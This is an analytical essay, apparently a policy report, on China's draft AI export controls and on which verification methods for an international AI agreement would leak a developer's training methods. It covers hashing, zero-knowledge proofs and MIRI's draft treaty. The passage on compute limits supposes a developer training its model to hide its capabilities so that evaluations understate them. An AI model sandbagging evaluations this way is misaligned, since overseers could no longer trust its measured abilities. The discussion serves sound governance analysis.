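The compute threshold matches the one in a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs above it. It is high by Chinese standards. V4-Pro took about a tenth as much compute and Kimi K3 about a quarter, although these estimates leave out reinforcement learning. The parameter limit is much closer to the size of existing Chinese models. Chan says Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed it, while V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below it.

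Neither number measures capability very well. The compute threshold would miss the most efficient developers, which need fewer FLOP for the same result. The ranking, which appears in the headline of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), can catch an excellent model however little compute it took. But it is the least predictable of the three, because a model's position depends on the tests and can change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

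The exceptions are broad. The ministry's spokesperson explained them in published answers to reporters on the same day:

| How the technology or model reaches foreigners | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), a website or an app | Outside the controls |
| Open-source release or academic paper that is already public | Outside the controls |
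| New open-source release of a restricted AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Restricted model installed on other servers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Prohibited technology | No export |

With an automatic licence, a company can essentially export as soon as it files the paperwork. The spokesperson offered the same treatment to joint research that uses foreign resources and to work on international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, would get further help with technology transfers for capacity building, technology sharing and rule-making. The government is evidently willing to share restricted technology with foreigners, but wants a say in who gets it.

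The draft is much milder than the strictest options officials considered in the summer. Foreign customers could still use the best Chinese models online, and developers could still publish new ones.

### The first registrations

Companies had to start registering at once, before the new catalogue was final. A company must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner's control. It has to name the recipient and the destination country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the deal's value. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

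The rule on foreign owners follows a recent dispute over Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents. The state planning agency demanded in April that Meta undo the purchase, according to a headline in Caixin. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports on the draft.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered within a week. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced this on 22 October. MiniMax confirmed its registration the next day in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The registration covers the open-source release and overseas licensing of several recent and forthcoming models.

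An industry analyst quoted in Cailian's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) expects the clearer procedure to reassure foreign customers worried about legal risks. The founder of a start-up told Cailian that smaller companies had previously had to guess where the limits were, so they had been cautious. Both comments are plausible, but registration is a much weaker test than a licence. Two well-known companies completed a new form quickly when the government wanted to show that the system worked, and nobody has yet seen how officials would treat a release that worried them.

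The period for public comments ended on 15 November, and the ministries have apparently not yet published a final version.

### How much does China value these methods?

The ministry says it is controlling AI technology for safety reasons. Its spokesperson said that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and that AI must remain under human control. The spokesperson also called the revision routine and said it targets no particular country. The safety reasons fit some of the entries well, especially those on malicious code and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. American officials have had similar worries. In June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it later lifted the restriction.

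Safety doesn't explain as easily why the draft also covers chip design and solar cell manufacturing. China has obvious commercial interests in both, although the ministry also cites military uses for solar technology. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which suggests that it cares about keeping a lead. Chinese analysts say more directly in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the catalogue helps prevent the outflow of core technologies.

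When China added battery technologies to its export restrictions in 2025, CSET took this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. That interpretation fits AI less well, because China is behind the United States and a model can be in the world's top ten without being the best. Listing a training method suggests that officials consider it worth controlling, but not necessarily that they think the leading developers lack it.

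Retaliation and bargaining are also possible motives. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that the draft could be a response to Western restrictions on technology. The draft also came a few weeks after China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. A government with controls it can later relax has something to offer in such talks, and it has good reason to say that the controls target nobody.

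The treatment of open-source releases is the best evidence that China doesn't see its training methods as vital secrets. An automatic licence to publish DeepSeek's next method would make little sense if officials thought it would give American developers a dangerous advantage. They may think that the leaders have equivalent methods, or that China gains more when its own developers share their results and foreigners build on Chinese models. DeepSeek's behaviour hasn't changed much either. The draft would restrict efficient ways of running models, among other technologies. Four days after it appeared, on 20 October, DeepSeek released the software framework that it uses to run its models, according to a headline in Yicai, which covers the registrations in *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).

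The draft could still make compulsory disclosure harder. If a Chinese developer showed an unpublished, restricted training method to a foreign inspector, the ministry could treat this as an export that needs a licence, even though the developer could publish the same method under an automatic licence. A treaty could make an exception, but only if China agreed. The government could also narrow the automatic licence later. Developers would have to file before each release of restricted technology, so officials would know what DeepSeek planned to publish in time to stop it.

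## Which inspections would reveal training methods, and can an agreement do without them?

An AI agreement could require a developer to reveal its training methods, or only to report how many chips it had used and for how long. Reporting chip use would harm a trailing developer much less than revealing its methods, and a Chinese developer probably wouldn't need an export licence to do it.

### What each disclosure gives away

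The table ranks disclosures by how much a competitor could learn from them about training methods, starting with the least revealing.

| Disclosure | What a competitor could learn about methods | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | How efficient the developer is, but not why | Whether a declared run stayed below a limit |
| Model size and architecture | The design, such as the type of attention and the number of active parameters | Whether the declared compute fits the model |
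| Weights | The architecture, and sometimes traces of the training hardware | What the model can do |
| Training code and logs | The optimizer, number formats, communication software and problems during the run | Whether the run happened as declared and used only permitted methods |
| Training data | The mixture of sources and how the developer cleaned or generated them | Whether the data included banned material or a rival's outputs |
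| Interviews and site visits | Potentially anything, including failed experiments and plans | Whether there was undeclared work |

This ranking is a rough judgement, and it would change if it counted everything a developer could lose. Weights reveal little about how a developer trained a model, but they are the finished product. Handing them to a rival would not harm DeepSeek, which publishes them anyway, but would greatly harm OpenAI. Data ranks as more revealing than code because DeepSeek attributed the important changes in V4.1-Flash's post-training to data and practice tasks, not to new algorithms. Interviews and visits come last, as the most revealing, because staff know about everything else on the list and because a visitor can pick up an insight from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn.

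*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between declaring which chips a developer owns and declaring what it does with them. A declaration of use would contain weights, data and training code that a competitor could use directly, while a list of chips would be much less useful to them.

Even total compute reveals something, though. Suppose the leader declares 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that scores 85% on a public test, and the trailing developer declares 2 × 10²⁵ for one that scores 80%. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a score by 0.789. The log-odds here are 1.735 and 1.386, so the leader's advantage in effective compute is

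10^((1.735 − 1.386) / 0.789) ≈ 2.8

But the leader used 5 times as much compute, so the trailing developer must be about 5 / 2.8, or 1.8, times as efficient. The leader now knows that there is something to learn and roughly what it is worth, but not whether the factor comes from architecture, data, distillation or undeclared compute. One pair of models is also weak evidence, since efficiency varies widely even among models from the same company.

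Outsiders have trouble even inferring the chips used to train a model from its results. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) says that confirming DeepSeek's claimed training speedup of about 45 times would require buying H800 chips, reproducing DeepSeek's low-level code and measuring the result, which would be slow and expensive. A simulation could suggest an answer but not confirm it. The paper recommends looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

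This dates from April 2025, and Unemployment Labs has since found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in published weights. A developer therefore can't be sure how much others will later learn from what it discloses today. If it obtained chips illegally, it has a separate reason not to declare its compute.

An inspector can sometimes check a limit on compute without knowing anything about the model. A chip can't exceed its maximum speed, so

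C ≤ chip-hours × 3,600 × maximum operations per second

V3's main training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 has the same maximum speed as Nvidia's H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the run can't have used more than about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure was about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the limit were 2 × 10²⁵, records of chips and hours would be enough to show that DeepSeek had complied. If it were 10²⁵, DeepSeek would also have to show how busy its chips had been, or reveal the model's size and number of training tokens. An agreement with generous limits can therefore use inspections that reveal less.

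### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

Arms races are expensive for both sides, yet rivals seldom agree to avoid them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) blame the side effects of monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that the other country is complying, but whatever else they see may help their own country in a war. If no level of access is both revealing enough and safe enough, the rivals will not reach an agreement.

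Their model makes this precise. Let τ be the probability that monitoring detects cheating in a given period, λ the probability that secret arming succeeds in that period, k the cost of arming, and G the gain from success compared with being punished. S is the value that both sides together gain from having an agreement. If we leave out a discount factor close to 1, the agreement can deter cheating only if

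[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the most that a cheater can expect to lose, since the agreement ends if the arming succeeds or if the other side detects it. The right side is the expected benefit of cheating. With λ = 0.1, S = 2, k = 0.1 and G = 10, monitoring has to detect cheating at least 39% of the time. If G rises to 15, the requirement rises to 67%. τ also has an upper limit, above which the monitoring side learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep to the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the upper limit is at least as high as the lower one.

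Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied were large, accounting for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Governments also had other reasons to refuse, and historical cases can't fully separate these reasons.

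The problem is worst when the thing to inspect is small, easy to disguise or close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. A ban on producing weapons material would require inspecting a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning existing material into bombs could require inspecting many military bases. Training compute is more like producing weapons material, because a large cluster of chips is hard to hide. Algorithmic research is more like turning the material into bombs, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it.

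The earlier illustration, in which the leader's private multiplier is 3, the trailing side's is 4 and the ratio of effective compute is 7.5, shows how much leakage a trailing developer could tolerate. Suppose the trailing side values an agreement enough to accept a ratio of 10. If inspections pass on a share x of its methods' value, measured on a logarithmic scale, the ratio becomes

7.5 × 4^x

which stays below 10 only if x is less than about 0.21. But if inspections leak equally in both directions, the ratio is 7.5 × (4/3)^x, which never exceeds 10 even if everything leaks. A trailing developer should therefore care at least as much about whether inspections are reciprocal as about whether they are leakproof.

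Inspections that reveal training methods are also harder to undo than inspections of a military base. A country can expel inspectors and move its missiles, but a rival that has learned an algorithm can keep using it.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Even a series of bare totals could reveal how often a developer runs experiments, and records of idle or broken chips could reveal how reliable a country's hardware is. Daley worries about a vicious circle in which a country restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions create doubt about its compliance, and sceptics on the other side then demand more access. Better analysis software could speed this up, because it helps inspectors detect cheating but also helps them infer things they weren't supposed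 to learn.

Nobody has seen this happen with AI, but nuclear negotiators ran into a similar problem. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

### Checking a training run without reading it

An inspector might be able to confirm facts about a training run without seeing the code or data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this with hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it.

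1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip saves the part of the model's weights that is in its memory and records a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, its data in the order used, and intermediate copies of the weights. The inspector gets only hashes of the transcript.
3. The inspector examines a random sample of chips, either at the data centre or at a neutral site, checks them for tampering and collects the hashes.
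4. The developer loads the real transcript into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster reruns a few stretches of training to see whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. It then tests whether the run followed the rules and reports the result.

Sampling makes this practical. If a forbidden run used 1% of a developer's chips, an inspector who examines n random chips has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of finding at least one of them, so 230 chips are enough for a 90% chance. Shavit also allows for chips that happened to save nothing in the relevant period. With 10 million chips in the world, he estimated that detecting any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

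The rival would still learn the number of chips, the dates of the runs and the results of the tests. A pass or fail reveals at most one bit, but that can be too much if the rival chooses the questions. A single question could establish whether a developer uses a particular method, and twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possible designs. The developer would therefore want to see the tests beforehand, but Baker and colleagues point out that it could then prepare for them. They suggest software that lets a test run the model without reading individual weights.

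The larger problem is that nobody has a fully reliable way to check transcripts. Two runs of the same training steps produce different results because of tiny differences in hardware, and a dishonest developer could try to forge a transcript that fits the saved weights. Three years after Shavit's proposal, *OVIG* (2026) still describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimized training. It instead compares gradients, the signals that determine how the parameters change, and allows for the differences that honest reruns produce. A developer can make cheating harder by handing over a hash of its training data before a run begins, but this works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during the run.

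Baker and colleagues describe six ways of verifying an agreement, each of which could in principle work alone. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two others attach devices to the chips to record network traffic or power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. These three could start soonest, while developers could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break today's chip security.

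The verification techniques that would best protect a developer's secret training methods are the least ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Relying on inspections would help governments reach an agreement sooner, but it would bring inspectors closer to the code and the people who wrote it.

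*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would keep inspectors further away. Devices on every cable leaving a data centre hash all the traffic, and the inspector receives only the hashes. Passive optical splitters let the developer see everything sent to the inspector and confirm that it contains nothing else. The inspector can later pick some of the hashes and require the developer to produce the matching data inside a confidential facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

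This hides the content of the traffic, though the number of hashes presumably still reveals how busy the data centre is. The taps are better at catching a developer that smuggles out a secretly trained model than at detecting the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The system would also need the confidential facility, and guards to make sure no other cable or transmitter connects the data centre to the outside.

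### What cryptography can hide

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one to confirm a model's score on a test. The developer first commits to a set of weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the test and proves that the score came from those weights.

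The prototype took 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. The proof hides the weights and training data, but the architecture has to be public. DeepSeek would have nothing new to reveal, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to disclose designs they keep secret.

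The proof also doesn't show how the developer trained the model or how much compute it used. Proving the training itself is far slower. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier method that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image model tiny by current standards. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

Some questions may be impossible to settle in complete secrecy. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method works for all checks that depend on an outside judgement or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. The paper is about the output of AI models, but a rule against dangerous training methods would seem to raise the same difficulty, because an expert would have to look at a method to judge it. A limit on FLOP doesn't have this problem, since a program can check it.

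Chiesa and colleagues offer a way around the difficulty. If the expert digitally signs each answer, the developer can prove that it received a favourable opinion without showing the method to anyone else. But the expert still sees the method, so both sides need an expert they can trust.

### Inspectors who must keep secrets

The IAEA is the usual model for such an arrangement. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the agency's rules require it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, and their paper contains a full draft treaty.

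The draft itself would protect secrets less well. It would require an international technical body to keep its findings confidential but pass them unfiltered to the American and Chinese governments, so that each could check the other's compliance. The US government would then see whatever the body learned about DeepSeek's methods.

A truly neutral body would be better for DeepSeek, but it might have trouble finding staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total. An inspector who understood frontier training could easily have come from one of those companies, and might return to one knowing a rival's method.

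Some developers already have to give regulators information about training. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and main design choices, the sources of the data and how the company cleaned it, and the compute used. Companies must also publish a summary of their training content. The authorities can therefore ask for something from nearly every row of the table, though a description of a training method reveals much less than the code.

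The EU AI Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, to ask only for what they strictly need, and to delete data they no longer need. An AI treaty could copy these rules, but under MIRI's draft, the governments that receive the information are the two main rivals. The European Commission, by contrast, doesn't train frontier models and has little reason to pass DeepSeek's methods to OpenAI.

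An efficient developer also has fewer duties under the act. The stricter duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ by the usual formula, though reinforcement learning might push it over the threshold. The act exempts most open-source models below the threshold from the documentation requirement, so DeepSeek might not have to explain how it trained V4-Pro so efficiently.

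Authorities can't easily verify the information they receive about training data either. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), whether a given text counts as part of a training set is inherently fuzzy, partly because developers process their data before using it.

### Waiting, or disclosing at the same time

A developer loses less by disclosing a method later. In the earlier example, the trailing side would lose 9 months of exclusive use if it disclosed immediately. If it disclosed after d months, it would lose 9 − d months, so a delay of 9 months would remove the loss. At the usual rate of progress, a factor of 3 a year, other improvements would by then have raised training efficiency by a factor of about 2.3, so the old method would probably matter less anyway.

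The drawback of delayed disclosure is that an inspector who reads the training code nine months later can't stop the run. Existing hashing technology can guard against tampering during the delay, since the developer can hand over a hash of the file immediately and the file itself later. It could work for an agreement that punishes violations or shares lessons about safety, but not for one meant to stop a dangerous model from being built.

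Simultaneous exchange solves a different problem, the fear of going first, which the Baruch Plan had raised for the Soviet Union. The 1991 START treaty is a more successful precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and any equipment needed to read it.

Two AI developers could exchange their methods in small batches. If the trailing side in the illustration divides its methods into four equally valuable batches, each is worth a factor of 4^(1/4), or about 1.4. A leader that takes the first batch and then quits the exchange raises the ratio from 7.5 to only 10.6, rather than to the 30 it would reach by receiving everything at once.

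Real methods don't divide so evenly, and a single page could contain most of the value. Each side would also have to confirm that the other had handed over its genuine methods, which brings back the unsolved problem of checking transcripts. And exchanging in batches protects only against cheating. If both sides keep their word, the ratio still ends at 10, as it would after any full exchange.

### When the limit is on compute

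A limit on training compute gives the parties the best reason to ask about methods, because the same number of FLOP produces better models every year. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than a third of what V3 took. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, a run at the limit gives the same result after t years as

10²⁴ × 3^t

FLOP would give today. After two years that is 9 × 10²⁴, about as much as V4-Pro used.

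The limit would have to fall by a factor of 3 every year to keep capability constant. It would reach 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). Sixteen H100 chips can do that much calculation in about a week, and MIRI's draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. Eventually no acceptable amount of inspection would be enough to enforce the limit.

The parties could still adjust the limit without learning how anyone's methods work. They can tell how fast efficiency is improving from compute and test scores, as in the example of the models that scored 80% and 85%. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP do better every year, the parties can estimate the efficiency gain and lower the limit by the same factor. MIRI's draft does something like this by having the technical body evaluate medium-sized models.

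The weakness of this approach is that a developer that expects good scores to bring a lower limit has a reason to make its model do badly. Choosing the questions after the weights are sealed stops the developer from training for the test, but not from training the model to hide what it can do. An inspector who suspected this might want to see the training code after all.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute or capability can last indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, giving governments time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. If preparing those defences took too long, an agreement could slow chip production or restrict algorithmic experiments that need a lot of compute. Inspectors could detect many such experiments from their chip use, without reading the code.

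A compute limit would also change how much the trailing side needs its secrets. If both developers in the illustration were limited to 10 units of compute per training run, the leader's effective compute would be 10 × 3 = 30 and the trailing developer's would be 10 × 4 = 40.

| | Leader's effective compute | Trailing developer's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 300 | 40 | 7.5 |
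| Limit, methods stay secret | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Limit, both sides' methods leak | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| Limit, only the trailing developer's methods leak | 120 | 40 | 3 |

Even in the last row, the trailing developer is much closer to the leader than it was without an agreement. The trailing developer loses its secrets, but the leader can no longer use its extra chips to train a bigger model. The leader could still use them to run experiments and serve customers, so the table overstates how even the competition would be. The leader also has less reason to sign. As Daley observes, a country that expects a large lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage won't want to share even advance warning of its training runs.

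### Restricting the methods themselves

Scher and colleagues propose a more drastic step: stopping methods from improving. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They argue that a compute limit alone would fail even if inspectors enforced it perfectly, because steady progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's models.

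Under the draft, a developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit all its training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing and confirm that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. To protect secrets, staff see the data under supervision, the developer logs their access, and inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, though they would still remember what they had read.

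To enforce the research restrictions, officials would also interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organizations. These are the most revealing forms of inspection, and technology that protects confidentiality can't easily replace them. Inspectors can count chips without seeing any code, but they need to know how an algorithm works to tell whether it is new.

MIRI's draft agreement would also make secret methods less valuable. A developer couldn't legally use an unapproved method in any run above 10²² FLOP, and getting a method approved would presumably require describing it to a body that tells both governments. A trailing developer would therefore gain little by keeping such a method secret while the agreement lasted. But if the agreement collapsed, the side with more chips could immediately use everything it had learned. The trailing side's risk under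 an agreement like this depends mostly on how long it expects the agreement to last.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. They consider the risks acceptable because they think continued competition could lead to human extinction. A government that thinks extinction is less likely would have more reason to prefer a compute limit that inspectors can check from chips, hours and test scores, even if it has to keep lowering the limit.
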